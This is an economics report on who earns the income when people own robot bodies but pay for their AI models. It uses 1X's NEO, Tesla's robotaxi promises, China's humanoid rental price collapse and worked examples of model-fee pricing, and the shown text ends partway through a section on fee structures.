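# Owning a Robot While Renting Its Intelligence: Who Gets the Income

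## What is owned, what is rented and what owners are promised

A person can now order a humanoid robot for the home, or buy a car whose maker promises that it will one day drive itself, and legally own the machine. But the machine's ability to work depends on AI software, and often on remote computers, remote staff and a booking service, which belong to another company that may charge for them. Farmers with computerized tractors and people with smartphones already live with versions of this arrangement. It raises the question of how much of the money such a machine earns or saves goes to its owner, and how much to the maker, the software supplier, the booking platform and the customer.

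In this report, a robot is any machine that does physical work under the control of AI software, including a driverless car. The model is the trained AI software that perceives the surroundings, plans and moves the machine. The maker builds and sells the robot's body. The model supplier owns the model and charges for its use, and is often the same company as the maker.

### The parts and who controls them

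The buyer of a robot takes home a body and a computer, but most of what makes them useful stays with somebody else.

| Part | Who usually controls it | How the owner usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Body: frame, motors, cameras, battery | The owner, after the sale | Purchase price, or a monthly subscription |
| On-board computer | The owner has the chip; the maker decides what software runs on it | Within the price of the body |
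| Model licence: permission to use the model without owning it | The model supplier | Subscription, share of revenue, or within the purchase price |
| Cloud inference: running the model on remote computers | The model supplier, or a data-center company that it pays | Charge per use, or within a subscription |
| Remote human help | The maker, through its staff | Charge per session, or within the price |
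| Software updates | The maker or the model supplier | Subscription, or free for some period |
| App store or booking platform, where owners find software or customers | The platform company, sometimes the maker itself | Commission, a share of each sale |

Whatever the owner pays the model supplier, by the month, by use or as a share of revenue, is the model fee.

NEO, a home robot from 1X, has nearly all of these layers. 1X launched it in October 2025 at $20,000 for early access with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that would ship later (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The body is five and a half feet tall and weighs 66 pounds. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, lists an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer, a general-purpose model named Redwood AI that learns and repeats chores, and a language model for conversation. The owner schedules work through 1X's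 app.

Much of the processing seems to happen inside the robot. According to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, the robot makes basic decisions locally and doesn't need a constant link to a data center. Shapiro's *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* (2025) relays 1X's statement that the robot sends limited sensor data to the company's servers when needed to fulfil a particular request. Shapiro wrote the article with ChatGPT's help, so this detail deserves some caution.

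NEO relies on human operators more than a buyer might expect. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot and sees through its cameras. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that an operator carried out every task when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. The sessions also produce training data. As Компьютерра points out, early buyers pay for the robot and then provide their homes as a training ground for later machines. Owners therefore compensate the model supplier partly in data, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

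1X adds abilities to its NEO robot through updates. In January 2026, it announced a new "World Model" that draws on internet video and robot data and, the company says, lets NEO attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered (1X, 2026). An owner's robot can therefore improve after the sale, at a pace the supplier sets.

SlashGear reports that the $20,000 purchase price includes a three-year warranty and premium support, and that purchasers need no subscription. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that subscribers must commit to at least six months. For now, then, purchasers pay no separate fee for the model, because 1X includes the model, its updates and the remote staff in one price. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), though, the company can change the final price until it accepts an order, and buyers first see the full terms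 of sale at the point of purchase. The refundable $200 deposit secures little more than a place on a waiting list.

As far as the public record shows, 1X had not begun delivering NEO to customers by early November 2026. The company has opened a factory in Hayward, California, with capacity for 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private customers. An October 25 article in Компьютерра describes a robot on sale with deliveries planned for 2026, although its headline says humanoids have finally reached people's apartments. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", though some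 1X employees were using a spare NEO head at home to run their televisions. NEO is good evidence of how a company packages and prices the layers, but not yet of what an owner gains.

### User cost, ordinary return, rent and surplus

A hypothetical robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years. Each year, its owner pays $1,000 for upkeep and a $3,000 model fee, and sells 2,000 hours of the robot's work. The interest rate is 5%.

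User cost is the yearly cost of holding a machine, which is the interest on the money tied up in it plus the loss in its value. In its first year the example robot loses $4,000 of value and ties up $20,000 that could have earned $1,000 elsewhere, so its user cost is $5,000. By the fifth year only $4,000 is tied up and the user cost is $4,200. Five equal yearly payments of about $4,620 would be worth the same as the user costs over the five years.

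The same method works for comparing NEO's two prices. The subscription costs $5,988 a year. Buying would cost about $4,620 a year if the robot lasted five years and then had no value, but about $7,340 a year if it lasted only the three years of its warranty. The two options cost the same if it lasts a little under four years. Buyers take the risk that the robot fails early or that a much better one soon appears, whereas 1X carries that risk for subscribers.

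The ordinary return is what the same money would earn in another investment of similar risk. In the example it is 5%, which user cost already includes. Economists use "rent" to mean income above the ordinary return that somebody earns because a thing is scarce or protected from competition, rather than a payment for hire. The holder of a taxi licence in a city that issues few of them earns rent. An owner whose robot covers its other costs and returns 5% earns the ordinary return but no rent.

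Surplus is the most customers would pay for the robot's work, minus what the work costs to provide. Suppose customers would pay up to $12 an hour, or $24,000 for the year, and running the model costs its supplier $500. The work then costs $6,120 to provide (upkeep, user cost and those $500), so the surplus is $17,880. The calculation uses the supplier's $500 cost rather than the $3,000 model fee, because anything the supplier charges above its cost only moves money between the parties. The same is true of any commission above the platform's own costs. The parties can divide the $17,880 in many ways, so we can infer very little about the owner's share from the size of the surplus.

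### Using a robot and selling its work

If the going price of robot cleaning falls from $10 an hour to $6, an owner who sells cleaning earns $4 less per hour, which her customers save. An owner who uses her robot only to clean her own house is her own customer, so she loses no income, though she may question buying a robot rather than hiring one.

She has reason to wonder, because a household uses a robot for few hours. The example robot costs $8,620 a year in upkeep, user cost and model fees. That is $4.31 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, but more than $16 an hour if it does ten hours of chores a week. Renting out the robot is attractive because it would otherwise sit idle for many hours in almost every household that might buy one.

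1X limits its NEO robot to "personal, domestic use only" and forbids resale, so early buyers can't earn money from it and benefit only from the household chores it does, such as laundry. Tesla has told its customers something quite different.

### The promise of an income

At an investor event in April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that a Tesla working as a driverless taxi could earn its owner up to $30,000 a year. The figure depended on assumptions about fares, paid miles and Tesla's cut. Musk expected such taxis to be on the road in 2020.

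Musk was still making a version of this promise in 2025. On an earnings call that spring, he said that "most people are not going to buy cars." He said they would instead use the Tesla Network, a ride-hailing service with both company-owned and privately owned vehicles, and that people who did buy a Tesla could lease it to the network when they weren't using it. In *Musk says every Tesla is “capable of being a robotaxi”*, Molla also cited a Business Insider report that Tesla was fitting its own taxis with self-cleaning cameras and a second telecommunications unit. If a working taxi needs those parts, an ordinary owner's car may not qualify.

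Tesla's service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars that the company owned and ran. A month later, Musk told investors that owners would be able to add their cars in 2026, saying, "I'm not sure when next year, but confidently next year" (Oreskovic, 2025, *Elon Musk has a promise (for Tesla owners to rent robotaxis)*). Musk does not attach a dollar figure to the 2025 promise in either report. Owners would also compete for passengers with cars belonging to the company that supplies the model and runs the booking platform.

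Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, makes the more serious case for ownership in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He imagines a machine that can do a worker's job and earn what the worker earns now. If the worker owns the machine, the income continues and the worker's time is free. If somebody else owns it, that owner collects the earnings while the worker looks for a job at lower pay. Freeman concludes that ownership determines how technology affects people's well-being, however fast machines improve and whichever skills they replace. In a Harvard Magazine article with the same title, he states this as a law: "Income will increasingly come from ownership of robots or other forms of capital."

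This gives less support than the slogan suggests to the idea that a person can buy a robot and live partly on what it earns. Freeman counts AI programs as robots, along with machinery, so the owner he describes has both the software and the body. A person who owns the body but pays for the model has only part of what Freeman had in mind.

The thought experiment also assumes that the robot earns what the worker earned, which is in doubt. Another of Freeman's laws is that robots will get cheaper and push wages down. A robot does the same work as the person it replaces, so the same pressure should reduce what the robot earns. Freeman cites a 1965 analysis by the economist Herbert Simon, in which the gains from new technology go to whichever input is harder to expand. Historically that was labor, while the return on capital stayed roughly constant. By the same reasoning, if factories make robot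 bodies by the hundred thousand, the bodies look like the easier input to expand, and the model may well be the scarce one.

Freeman's remedies fit this reading better than the slogan does. He recommends employee share ownership above all, along with pension funds and mutual funds, and *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work* (Freeman, 2018) adds sovereign wealth funds. All of these give people stakes in companies. A pension fund with shares in a model supplier receives part of the model fee that a household with a robot pays.

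### Where the revenue goes

For an owner who sells a robot's work, every dollar of a year's takings goes to one of five places:

revenue = running costs + user cost + model fee + commission + whatever is left for the owner

Suppose the example robot sells its 2,000 hours at $6 an hour through a platform that keeps 20%, for revenue of $12,000. The costs are $1,000 for upkeep, $4,620 in user cost, $3,000 for the model fee and $2,400 for the commission, which leaves the owner $980. Because user cost already includes the ordinary return, that $980 is economic rent.

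Customers keep $12,000 of the $17,880 surplus, since they would have paid twice the price. The model supplier keeps $2,500 after its costs, the owner $980, and the platform $2,400 if its own costs are negligible. The maker's profit is part of the $20,000 purchase price and would add to this surplus. If the supplier raised its yearly fee by $980, the owner's rent would fall to zero, even though the robot did the same work for the same customers.

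## How competition among robot owners sets their income

The owner in the last example kept $980 because she could sell her robot's work at $6 an hour. That price depends on how many other people own robots and how easily more people can buy them. This section assumes for now that she finds her own customers instead of using the booking platform, so she pays no commission.

### From $15 an hour to $4.50

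The example robot's first-year user cost is $5,000 ($4,000 in lost value and $1,000 in interest). Upkeep and the model fee bring the total to $9,000, or $4.50 for each of the 2,000 hours, slightly more than the five-year average of $4.31.

Suppose ten people in a town own such robots, and customers will pay $15 an hour for the 20,000 hours on offer. Each owner takes in $30,000 and clears $21,000 above the ordinary return, which is more than the robot cost.

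Other people in the town can make the same calculation, so they buy robots too. The customers who would pay $15 already have all the hours they want at that price. A new owner therefore has to find customers who will pay only $14, and then the existing customers want that price too. Suppose each extra robot lowers the price by 50 cents.

| Robots in the town | Price per hour | Yearly revenue per robot | Rent per owner |
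|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15.00 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 20 | $10.00 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 30 | $5.00 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 31 | $4.50 | $9,000 | $0 |
| 36 | $2.00 | $4,000 | –$5,000 |

With 31 robots in town, an owner who has paid for upkeep, the model fee and the loss in value has $1,000 left. That is exactly the interest she could have earned elsewhere. The next buyer would face a price of $4 and earn nothing at all on his $20,000, so he keeps his money in the bank and entry stops. When anyone can enter, the price settles where

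price per hour = (user cost + upkeep + model fee) ÷ hours sold

This formula doesn't include what the work is worth to customers. If plenty of robots can do a job, it sells for $4.50 an hour whether the customer would have paid $12 or $50. Cost determines the price, so demand affects only how many robots the town ends up with. The customers who used to pay $15 an hour for 20,000 hours now save $210,000 a year, which equals the rent the first ten owners have lost. Other people buy 42,000 hours that they would not have bought at $15.

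### Why the price can fall below cost

The price can fall below $4.50. An owner who has already bought her robot can't get the $20,000 back except by selling the machine, so she will keep working as long as the price covers the upkeep and model fee she would save by stopping. Those come to $4,000 a year, or $2 an hour. If 36 people buy robots at about the same time, each expecting $15, the price can fall to $2. At that price the model supplier still collects $3,000 a year from every owner, while the owners get nothing towards the cost of their machines. The price stays low until enough robots wear out or are moved out of town.

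Households that hire out a robot's spare hours can keep the price low for much longer. A family that bought a robot for its own chores has already paid for the machine and, if the fee is a flat monthly one, for the model. An extra hour of hire adds only wear, perhaps 50 cents if upkeep rises in step with use, and some bother. If enough families do this, the price may never return to $4.50, and somebody who buys a robot purely as an investment won't recover the money. Musk's plan for Tesla owners is similar.

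### China's humanoid rental market

The closest thing to a real test began in early 2025, when robots from the Chinese maker Unitree danced on the Lunar New Year television gala. Shopping malls, car dealers and exhibition organizers wanted one. Unitree was selling its G1 humanoid for 99,000 yuan, or about $13,700. *Humanoid robot rental service booms in China* (Lam, 2025) describes a Hangzhou owner, Jin, who ordered three G1s and then four more. Jin charged at least 15,000 yuan a day and was fully booked until April. At 10,000 yuan a day, ten days of bookings repaid the purchase price, according to TMTPost's *China's Humanoid Rental Gold Rush Ends*.

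Rates then fell quickly. Red Star News's *百元可租机器狗，千元租人形机器人* (2026) gives a step-by-step account from rental dealers. *日租金从3万元跌至3000元 机器人租赁冰火两重天*, by Securities Times reporter 聂, and *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元* (2026), from the Hangzhou business daily 每日商报, give figures for 2026.

| When | Daily rate for a humanoid, yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the 2025 gala | 10,000 or more | Red Star News |
| March 2025 | 7,000–8,000 | Red Star News |
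| After the May 2025 holiday | 5,000 | Red Star News |
| Summer 2025 | 3,000–4,000 | Red Star News |
| April 2026 | 2,500–3,500 (G1) | 聂 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 (G1) | 每日商报 |

The timing is less certain than the table suggests. Tide News's *机器人租赁，价格战后拼什么* (2026) gives typical rates of 5,000 to 6,000 yuan as late as the first half of 2026, and 1,000 to 2,000 after the October holiday. Quotes varied widely even during the boom. One rental company told reporters in March 2025 that jobs in Hangzhou started at 3,000 yuan, while distant or peak-season jobs cost 10,000 to 20,000. Still, the accounts agree on where prices ended up and on the main reason.

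That reason is the entry of new rental firms. According to the company-records service Qichacha, 38,200 companies related to robot rental registered in 2025, 55.7% more than the year before, and about 153,000 existed by April 2026. This count is probably very broad. Zhou (2026), in *Booming supply in Shenzhen pushes down robot rental prices*, gives only about 1,500 new robot rental firms in 2025, a fifth of them in Shenzhen. The smaller figure is probably closer to the number of new businesses with robots to rent out, but it is still large for a market worth about 1 billion yuan that year. Many small investors entered expecting to get their money back within six months.

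The machines were also easy to get. By August 2026 Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids, and its rival Agibot had announced 15,000 robots in June. Caijing's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成，租赁市场告别猎奇红利* (2026) reports that new rental platforms published their prices, and one of them, Qingtian Zu, offered two-hour trials for 1 yuan in ten cities. Dealers who had relied on customers not knowing the going rate could no longer do so.

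Qingtian Zu's chief executive, Li Yiyan, said in April 2026 that a healthy rate was around 5,000 yuan a day and that the industry's costs would prevent a destructive price war. By October the going rate was less than half of Li's figure.

TMTPost estimates that at 1,000 yuan a day, an owner keeps barely 300 yuan per event after the costs of the technician, shipping, insurance and depreciation. Bookings also cluster around the New Year, the October holiday and company parties, and many robots stay in the warehouse in the slack months of March, April, July and August. Qingtian Zu had taken about 5,500 orders by April 2026, less than four months after its launch, and had access to more than 3,000 robots. That is fewer than two orders per robot, although one order may cover several machines and owners also find customers elsewhere. In the second half of 2025, more than 90% of the rental stalls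 in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, closed or moved out.

### Who still makes money from hire

The businesses that still do well charge for services as well as the machine. A Hangzhou rental manager told 聂 that the daily rate now mostly serves to attract customers. The profit comes from programming dances, martial-arts routines and greetings, and from sending an engineer to keep the robot upright. The programming often costs more than the rental, and a custom routine can cost more than 10,000 yuan. Xingshu, a Hangzhou company, has taught its robots to play football, table tennis and chess. Firms with dozens of machines and their own engineers fill the slack months with long contracts from schools, science centers and parks.

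Most of this income is pay for labor and skill. Someone who can choreograph robots but owns none could rent them at the new low rates and sell the same show. Qingtian Zu's partners already work partly this way, since they can draw extra machines from the platform's local depots for a big job and pay only for the use. According to TMTPost, the returns go to the people who run logistics and field service, not to those who simply own the hardware.

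Owners also bear risks that the daily rate may not cover. In March 2026 a humanoid performing in a mall in Linyi struck a boy who had crossed the safety line. Rental contracts rarely specify who is responsible for an accident, and a dealer in the same province told reporters that rental firms usually accept full responsibility to keep the customer.

The pattern may be repeating abroad. Robonow Global, an American company founded in March 2026, has more than 50 G1s and lists them at $3,000 a day, excluding shipping, set-up and an operator, according to 每日经济新闻's *日租约合人民币2万元，宇树机器人在美国“打工* (2026). At that rate, about ten hires would repay the $30,000 price of a developer version, according to 快科技's *宇树机器人开始海外接活赚钱！日租金3000美元 10次就能回本* (2026). The ratio of purchase price to daily rent was the same in China at the start of the boom.

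But Robonow reported only dozens of completed orders and ten more to come. At that price, it would need over 500 robot-days of hire to recover the cost of its more than 50 robots. An investor can learn little about income from a high list price without also knowing how many days were sold.

### How far the Chinese case carries

Customers were paying to see something new, which makes this market a poor guide to steady work. In January 2026 more than 95% of demand was for short hires, mostly at company parties, commercial events and tourist sites. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), a CNN report, quotes Ai Lin, an owner in Hangzhou who paid $30,000 for a robot and rents it out for 3,000 yuan a day, and who calls today's robots "oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own. As the novelty wore off, customers would have paid less even if nobody had bought another robot.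 The reports don't show how much of the fall in prices came from fading novelty and how much from more owners entering the market. Demand for steady work such as floor cleaning should hold up better.

The reported fall in rental rates also mixes two products. Early rates generally included transport, set-up and a technician, while some of the lowest rates in 2026 are for the bare machine. In October 2026, Red Star News found bare humanoids at 1,400 to 1,700 yuan a day and full service at around 3,000, with some basic models under 2,000. Full service had cost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a day at the start of 2025, so its price has fallen by at least 70%. That is less than the 90% in some reports but still enough to wipe out most of the early profit.

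Another difference is that the operators list costs for technicians, freight, repairs and insurance but no model fee. Their robots mostly perform set routines. A $3,000 model fee would raise the price that the owner of a house-cleaning robot must charge to break even, and the owner's position would also depend on what the model supplier did next.

The few prices for robots hired to work rather than perform are much lower. Qingtian Zu lists a commercial cleaning robot at 139 yuan a day. China Economic Net's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026) describes a company that charges 3,000 yuan a month, or about 100 a day, for a household robot that costs it more than 20,000 yuan to build. About seven months' rent would cover the building cost, if the robot lasts and the customer keeps it. This company both makes and owns the robot, so it collects the rent.

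### When new robots get cheaper

So far the example has assumed that a new robot always costs $20,000. Suppose the maker cuts the price to $16,000 after a year. A new owner's yearly cost is now $8,000 ($3,200 in lost value, $800 in interest, and the same upkeep and model fee), so competition pushes the price of work down to $4 an hour. The first owner's robot has four of its five years left and is worth about $12,800, which is $3,200 less than she expected. That extra loss is more than three times the $1,000 she counted on as her ordinary return for the year.

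If she had seen the price cut coming, she would have needed $6.10 an hour in that first year to break even. Part of what looks like rent in a new market is therefore compensation for a later loss. Buyers who don't foresee the price cut bear the loss.

Robots have become cheaper, though some of the best-known figures overstate the fall in price. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots* reports that Unitree's average humanoid sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 166,400 in 2025. Much of that fall comes from sales of smaller, less capable models such as the G1, which cost 99,000 yuan, compared with 650,000 for the full-size H1. Leju's Kuafu series is a better measure. Its average price fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025, from 414,000 yuan to 308,000. In June 2026, Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* reported that the starting price of Unitree's R1 had been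 cut from 39,900 yuan to 29,900. However, Gasgoo lists the lower price for a version called the AIR, so this cut may also partly reflect a different machine.

The G1 is the more instructive case because its starting price was 99,000 yuan in both February 2025 and August 2026, yet a used one sold for only about 50,000 by mid-2026. The price of a used robot depends on what it can earn, and the G1 was earning much less. An owner who bought at the peak could recover the 49,000 yuan loss in resale value with five days of hire at 10,000 yuan a day, but would need 49 days at 1,000 a day, before paying a technician.

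### When a platform holds the price up

Uber offers good evidence on whether a booking platform can protect robot owners from undercutting by setting a decent price. The company sets the fare, and almost anyone with a suitable car can drive.

Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed 36 American cities for 138 weeks between June 2014 and January 2017. Uber changed its basic fares in every city, but at different times, so the researchers could compare what happened before and after each change. When a fare rose, drivers earned more per trip and, at first, more per hour. Drivers then worked longer hours, more of them drove, and passengers took fewer trips. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were roughly back to their earlier level. The estimated lasting gain in hourly earnings from a 10% higher fare was 0.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable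 from zero.

Drivers lost the gain because the share of their working hours spent carrying passengers fell by about 7%. Passengers waited about 6% less time for a car, but paid more and on balance were probably worse off. In *Labor Market Equilibration*, an earlier version of the study, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle attribute the result to the fact that new drivers face few barriers and drivers' hours aren't limited. They also cite an older study of American estate agents, who take a fixed percentage of each sale but don't earn more when house prices rise, because more agents compete for the same houses.

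Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and owned its shares, and their result suits a company that wants to cut fares, so it calls for some caution. Their main earnings figure also leaves out fuel and wear. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, and it applies to the example robot. If a platform fixed the price at $15 an hour, people would keep buying robots until each one sold only 600 hours a year and brought in $9,000. About 33 robots would share the work that ten could do, and each would be idle for 70% of the hours it could work. Their owners would earn the same ordinary return as they would at $4.50.

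The effect could well be stronger for robots than for drivers. A driver gives up an evening to wait for passengers and eventually goes home, while a robot's owner gives up very little by leaving it available all day. However, robot owners are slower to leave the market, because they have to find a buyer for a $20,000 machine, whereas a driver can switch off the app and take another job.

### The treadmill

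In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar problem among farmers, which he called a treadmill. The first farmers to use a better method produce more cheaply and still sell at the old price, so they gain. Their neighbors copy them, output grows and the price falls. The farmers who waited now get less for their crop while their costs stay the same. "This price decline acts as a burr under the saddle of followers," Cochrane wrote, as quoted in Godden's *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change* (1986). The followers then adopt the method too, but only to recover the income they lost. The international agricultural assessment on the Weltagrarbericht site calls the early gain a windfall profit and the later stage a price squeeze.

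Suppose a new robot costs the same to own as the example robot but does twice as much work. Its first owner sells 4,000 hours' worth of work at the old price of $4.50 and earns $9,000 of rent. As others buy the new model, the price of the same work falls to $2.25. The old robot then brings in $4,500 a year, which is $500 more than its upkeep and model fee. Its owner can buy the new model, keep running the old one for that $500, or stop.

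Cochrane's account, as Godden sets out, requires that new methods keep coming, that each farmer take the market price as given, that people buy little more food when it gets cheaper, and that supply grow faster than demand. The condition about cheaper food may not hold for robots. People might buy so much more cleaning or transport at a quarter of the present price that total spending on robot work would rise. That would make room for more owners, but it would not raise the return for each of them, because new owners would keep entering until the return was ordinary again.

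Godden also doubts that falling prices push farmers to adopt new technology. A farmer who expects a lower price for wheat has less reason to spend money to grow more. By Godden's figures, the price of farm machinery and other plant in Britain fell even faster than the price of crops between 1950 and 1970, so buying it still paid. I think the same is likely to happen with robots, and a person who buys one in 2028 at a much lower price may do fine at an hourly rate that ruins someone who bought in 2026.

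Early adoption is less rewarding with robots than with tractors because much of a robot's improvement comes from the model, which the supplier can update for every owner on the same night. If all the robots in town become 20% faster at once, no owner has a head start, and the price of the work begins to fall immediately.

### When owners do keep rent

The $4.50 result needs robots that anyone can buy, use anywhere and run equally well. Owners keep rent when one of these conditions fails.

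Jin's robots in early 2025 show that scarcity raises owners' income only until the factory makes enough robots to meet demand. The seller can also take part of the gain by charging more for the machine. The American streamer Kai Cenat reportedly paid $70,000 for a G1, about five times its list price in China. Someone who bought at that price to rent the robot out would have given the seller most of the extra income from scarcity in advance.

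A limit on the number of operators keeps their income high for longer. If the town issued only ten permits for cleaning robots, the price would stay at $15 and each permit holder would clear $21,000 a year, because of the permit rather than the robot. If holders could sell their permits, and buyers expected the limit to last, a permit would cost around $420,000 at 5% interest. The first holders would keep that gain, and everyone who bought from them would earn the ordinary return. The same goes for a good site, such as the only charging spot beside a railway station, or an exclusive contract to clean an office tower. The tower's owner can also ask for a share, and probably will. The supply of farmland is similarly hard to expand, so land prices tend to absorb much of the benefit when crops sell for more.

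Some places are too small for two robots. Suppose a village buys 2,000 hours of robot work a year at $8 an hour. A single owner takes in $16,000, pays $9,000 in costs, and keeps $7,000 as economic rent. If a second owner split the work, each would take in $8,000 against costs of $9,000, so a sensible second owner stays away. This protection depends on distance. It works for a robot that somebody has to bring by van, but much less well for a driverless car that can come over from the next town when business there is slow.

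Skill and service are the most ordinary protection against competition, and in China the most common. Customers pay more for an owner who turns up, insures the machine, fixes it on the spot and knows what they want. But earning money this way means running a small business, with the usual hours and worries, so it differs from the passive income that Musk described in 2019.

### What customers keep

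Historically, the people who create a technology have kept very little of its value, so they may not get the rent that competition takes from robot owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the value of new technology over the whole period since the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* Innovators capture around 7% at first, and this share shrinks by about a fifth each year. Nearly all of the rest reaches customers through lower prices and better products.

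Nordhaus used the estimate to examine the stock market boom of the late 1990s. If new-economy companies could keep 90% of the value they created, their shares could plausibly have gained about $6 trillion, close to the actual gain between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 2.2%, the same technology would justify a small fraction of that gain.

For the example robot, 2.2% of the $17,880 surplus is about $390 a year, shared among everyone who invented the body and the model. The 2.2% is an average over decades and thousands of products, and a single company with a model that nobody can copy could earn far more. The low average is still a bad sign for an owner who hopes to live on a robot's earnings, because anyone else can order the same machine and she lacks the patents and secrets that protect inventors.

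Competition among robot owners benefits their customers. A household with ten hours of chores a week could hire a robot at the competitive price of $4.50 an hour for $2,340 a year, plus the cost of getting the robot to the house. Owning the example robot would cost the household $8,620.

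## How a model supplier sets its fee

So far, the owner of the example robot has paid $3,000 a year for its model, whether the robot's work sold for $15 an hour or $4.50. But the supplier sets that fee, and it has a strong incentive to raise it when owners earn $15 an hour.

A robot's body and its model are complements, meaning they are worth far more together than apart. Removing either one eliminates all the income, so we can't measure what each contributes that way. How the robot's owner and the model supplier divide the income depends mostly on which of them is easier to replace.

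### Ten places and eleven would-be owners

Suppose a town allows only ten cleaning robots, so the price stays at $15 an hour and each robot brings in $30,000 a year. Upkeep and first-year user cost come to $6,000. That leaves $24,000 for the owner and the only company with a working model to divide. (The supplier's own cost of running the model, $500 a year, is small enough to ignore for now.)

Suppose too that people in the town don't care who owns the robots, and that eleven people want to own one but the supplier will connect only ten. If the supplier charges $19,000, each of the ten owners keeps $5,000 above the ordinary return. The eleventh person would accept $1,000 above it, so the supplier can disconnect one of the ten and offer the place to the eleventh for $23,000, and both of them gain. The supplier can repeat this as long as any owner keeps much more than the ordinary return,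 so the fee rises to nearly $24,000.

Game theorists say a division is in the core if it survives this kind of poaching, meaning that no group could leave and earn more among themselves than the division gives them. Here the supplier and ten owners earn $240,000 in total. If one owner drops out, the eleventh person takes the empty place and the total stays the same, so the others would do better without any owner who was getting a share. Without the supplier, everybody earns nothing. The only division in the core therefore gives the supplier the whole $240,000 and the owners the ordinary return.

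This result depends on the spare person. If the town gave permits to ten named people who couldn't pass them on, losing one owner would cost the supplier up to $24,000, so that owner would have bargaining power. Any split of her $24,000 between them would then be in the core.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a single answer in both cases. It credits each participant with what their arrival adds, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could arrive. With ten irreplaceable owners, each adds $24,000 if she arrives after the supplier. If she arrives before the supplier, she adds nothing, and the supplier gets the credit later. The two orders are equally likely, so each owner's $24,000 is split evenly between her and the supplier. With twenty owners competing for ten places, the Shapley value gives each owner about $3,100, while the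 core gives her nothing.

An even split is a reasonable guess when a supplier negotiates with a large fleet that it can't easily replace. A household that finds a monthly price in an app has nobody to negotiate with, so the core describes its position better. The difference affects what a scarce permit is worth to a buyer. The permit in the earlier example is worth $420,000 only while the model fee stays at $3,000. It is worth $240,000 with an even split and nothing with a fee of $24,000.

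### The fee decides how many robots there are

Most towns will not limit the number of robots, so people will keep buying them until the price of the work just covers the cost, which includes the model fee. A supplier without rivals can therefore make robots scarce by raising its fee. The table uses the same town as before, where each extra robot lowers the price of the work by 50 cents, and now includes the supplier's $500 cost per robot.

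| Model fee per year | Robots in the town | Price per hour | Rent per owner | Supplier's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 31 | $4.50 | $0 | $77,500 |
| $10,000 | 24 | $8.00 | $0 | $228,000 |
| $17,000 | 17 | $11.50 | $0 | $280,500 |
| $24,000 | 10 | $15.00 | $0 | $235,000 |

The supplier earns the most with a fee of $17,000. Above that, it loses more from the robots nobody buys than it gains on the rest. Owners earn the ordinary return in every row, provided they knew the fee when they bought. The higher fee means customers pay $11.50 an hour instead of $4.50, so most of the savings that competition among owners would have brought them go to the model supplier.

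Cheaper robots don't help owners here either, because the supplier and the customers split the gain equally. If the price of a robot fell from $20,000 to $12,000, its first-year user cost would fall by $2,000. The supplier's best fee would rise by $1,000 to $18,000, and the price of work would fall to $11 an hour, saving each robot's customers $1,000 a year.

### Two monopolists charge more than one

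Those figures assume that the maker sells the body at cost. Suppose instead that one company is the only maker of robot bodies, another is the only supplier of models, and each sets its own price. The French economist Augustin Cournot analyzed the same pricing problem in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which manufacturers melt together to make brass. He showed that two separate monopolists charge more in total than one monopolist selling both, and earn less between them.

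In the example town, a single company selling both the body and the model would choose to have 17 robots, with work priced at $11.50 an hour, and would make $280,500 a year. Two separate companies would each add about $11,250 a year to the cost of a robot, which the maker would do by selling a $20,000 body for about $65,000. The price of work would rise to $14.50 an hour, the town would have only 11 robots, and the two companies would make $247,500 a year between them.

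Neither company wants to cut its price alone. If the maker lowered its yearly charge by $1,000, the town would buy a twelfth robot. The maker would give up $11,000 on the first eleven and earn $10,250 on the twelfth, so it would lose $750. The model supplier would gain $11,250 from the extra robot. A company that owned both businesses would gain $10,500 overall, so it would cut the price.

1X avoids this problem because it makes both NEO's body and its model. A company that sells only models benefits strongly from fierce competition among robot makers, because each dollar cut from the price of the body lets it charge a dollar more for the model. Robot owners benefit instead from competition among model suppliers.

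### Flat fee, charge per hour or share of revenue

Real owners earn different amounts from their robots. One robot may work on a busy shopping street and another at the edge of town. A supplier that could see every owner's accounts would charge each a different fee, but it usually can't see them.

Suppose ten owners each sell 2,000 hours a year at $15, and ten others each sell only 1,000. Each has $6,000 a year in other costs, so the busy owners could pay up to $24,000 a year for the model and the quiet ones up to $9,000. A flat fee of $24,000 loses the quiet owners and brings in $240,000. A flat fee of $9,000 keeps everyone but brings in $180,000. If the supplier charges $9 an hour instead, the busy owners pay $18,000 each, the quiet ones pay $9,000 each, and the total is $270,000.

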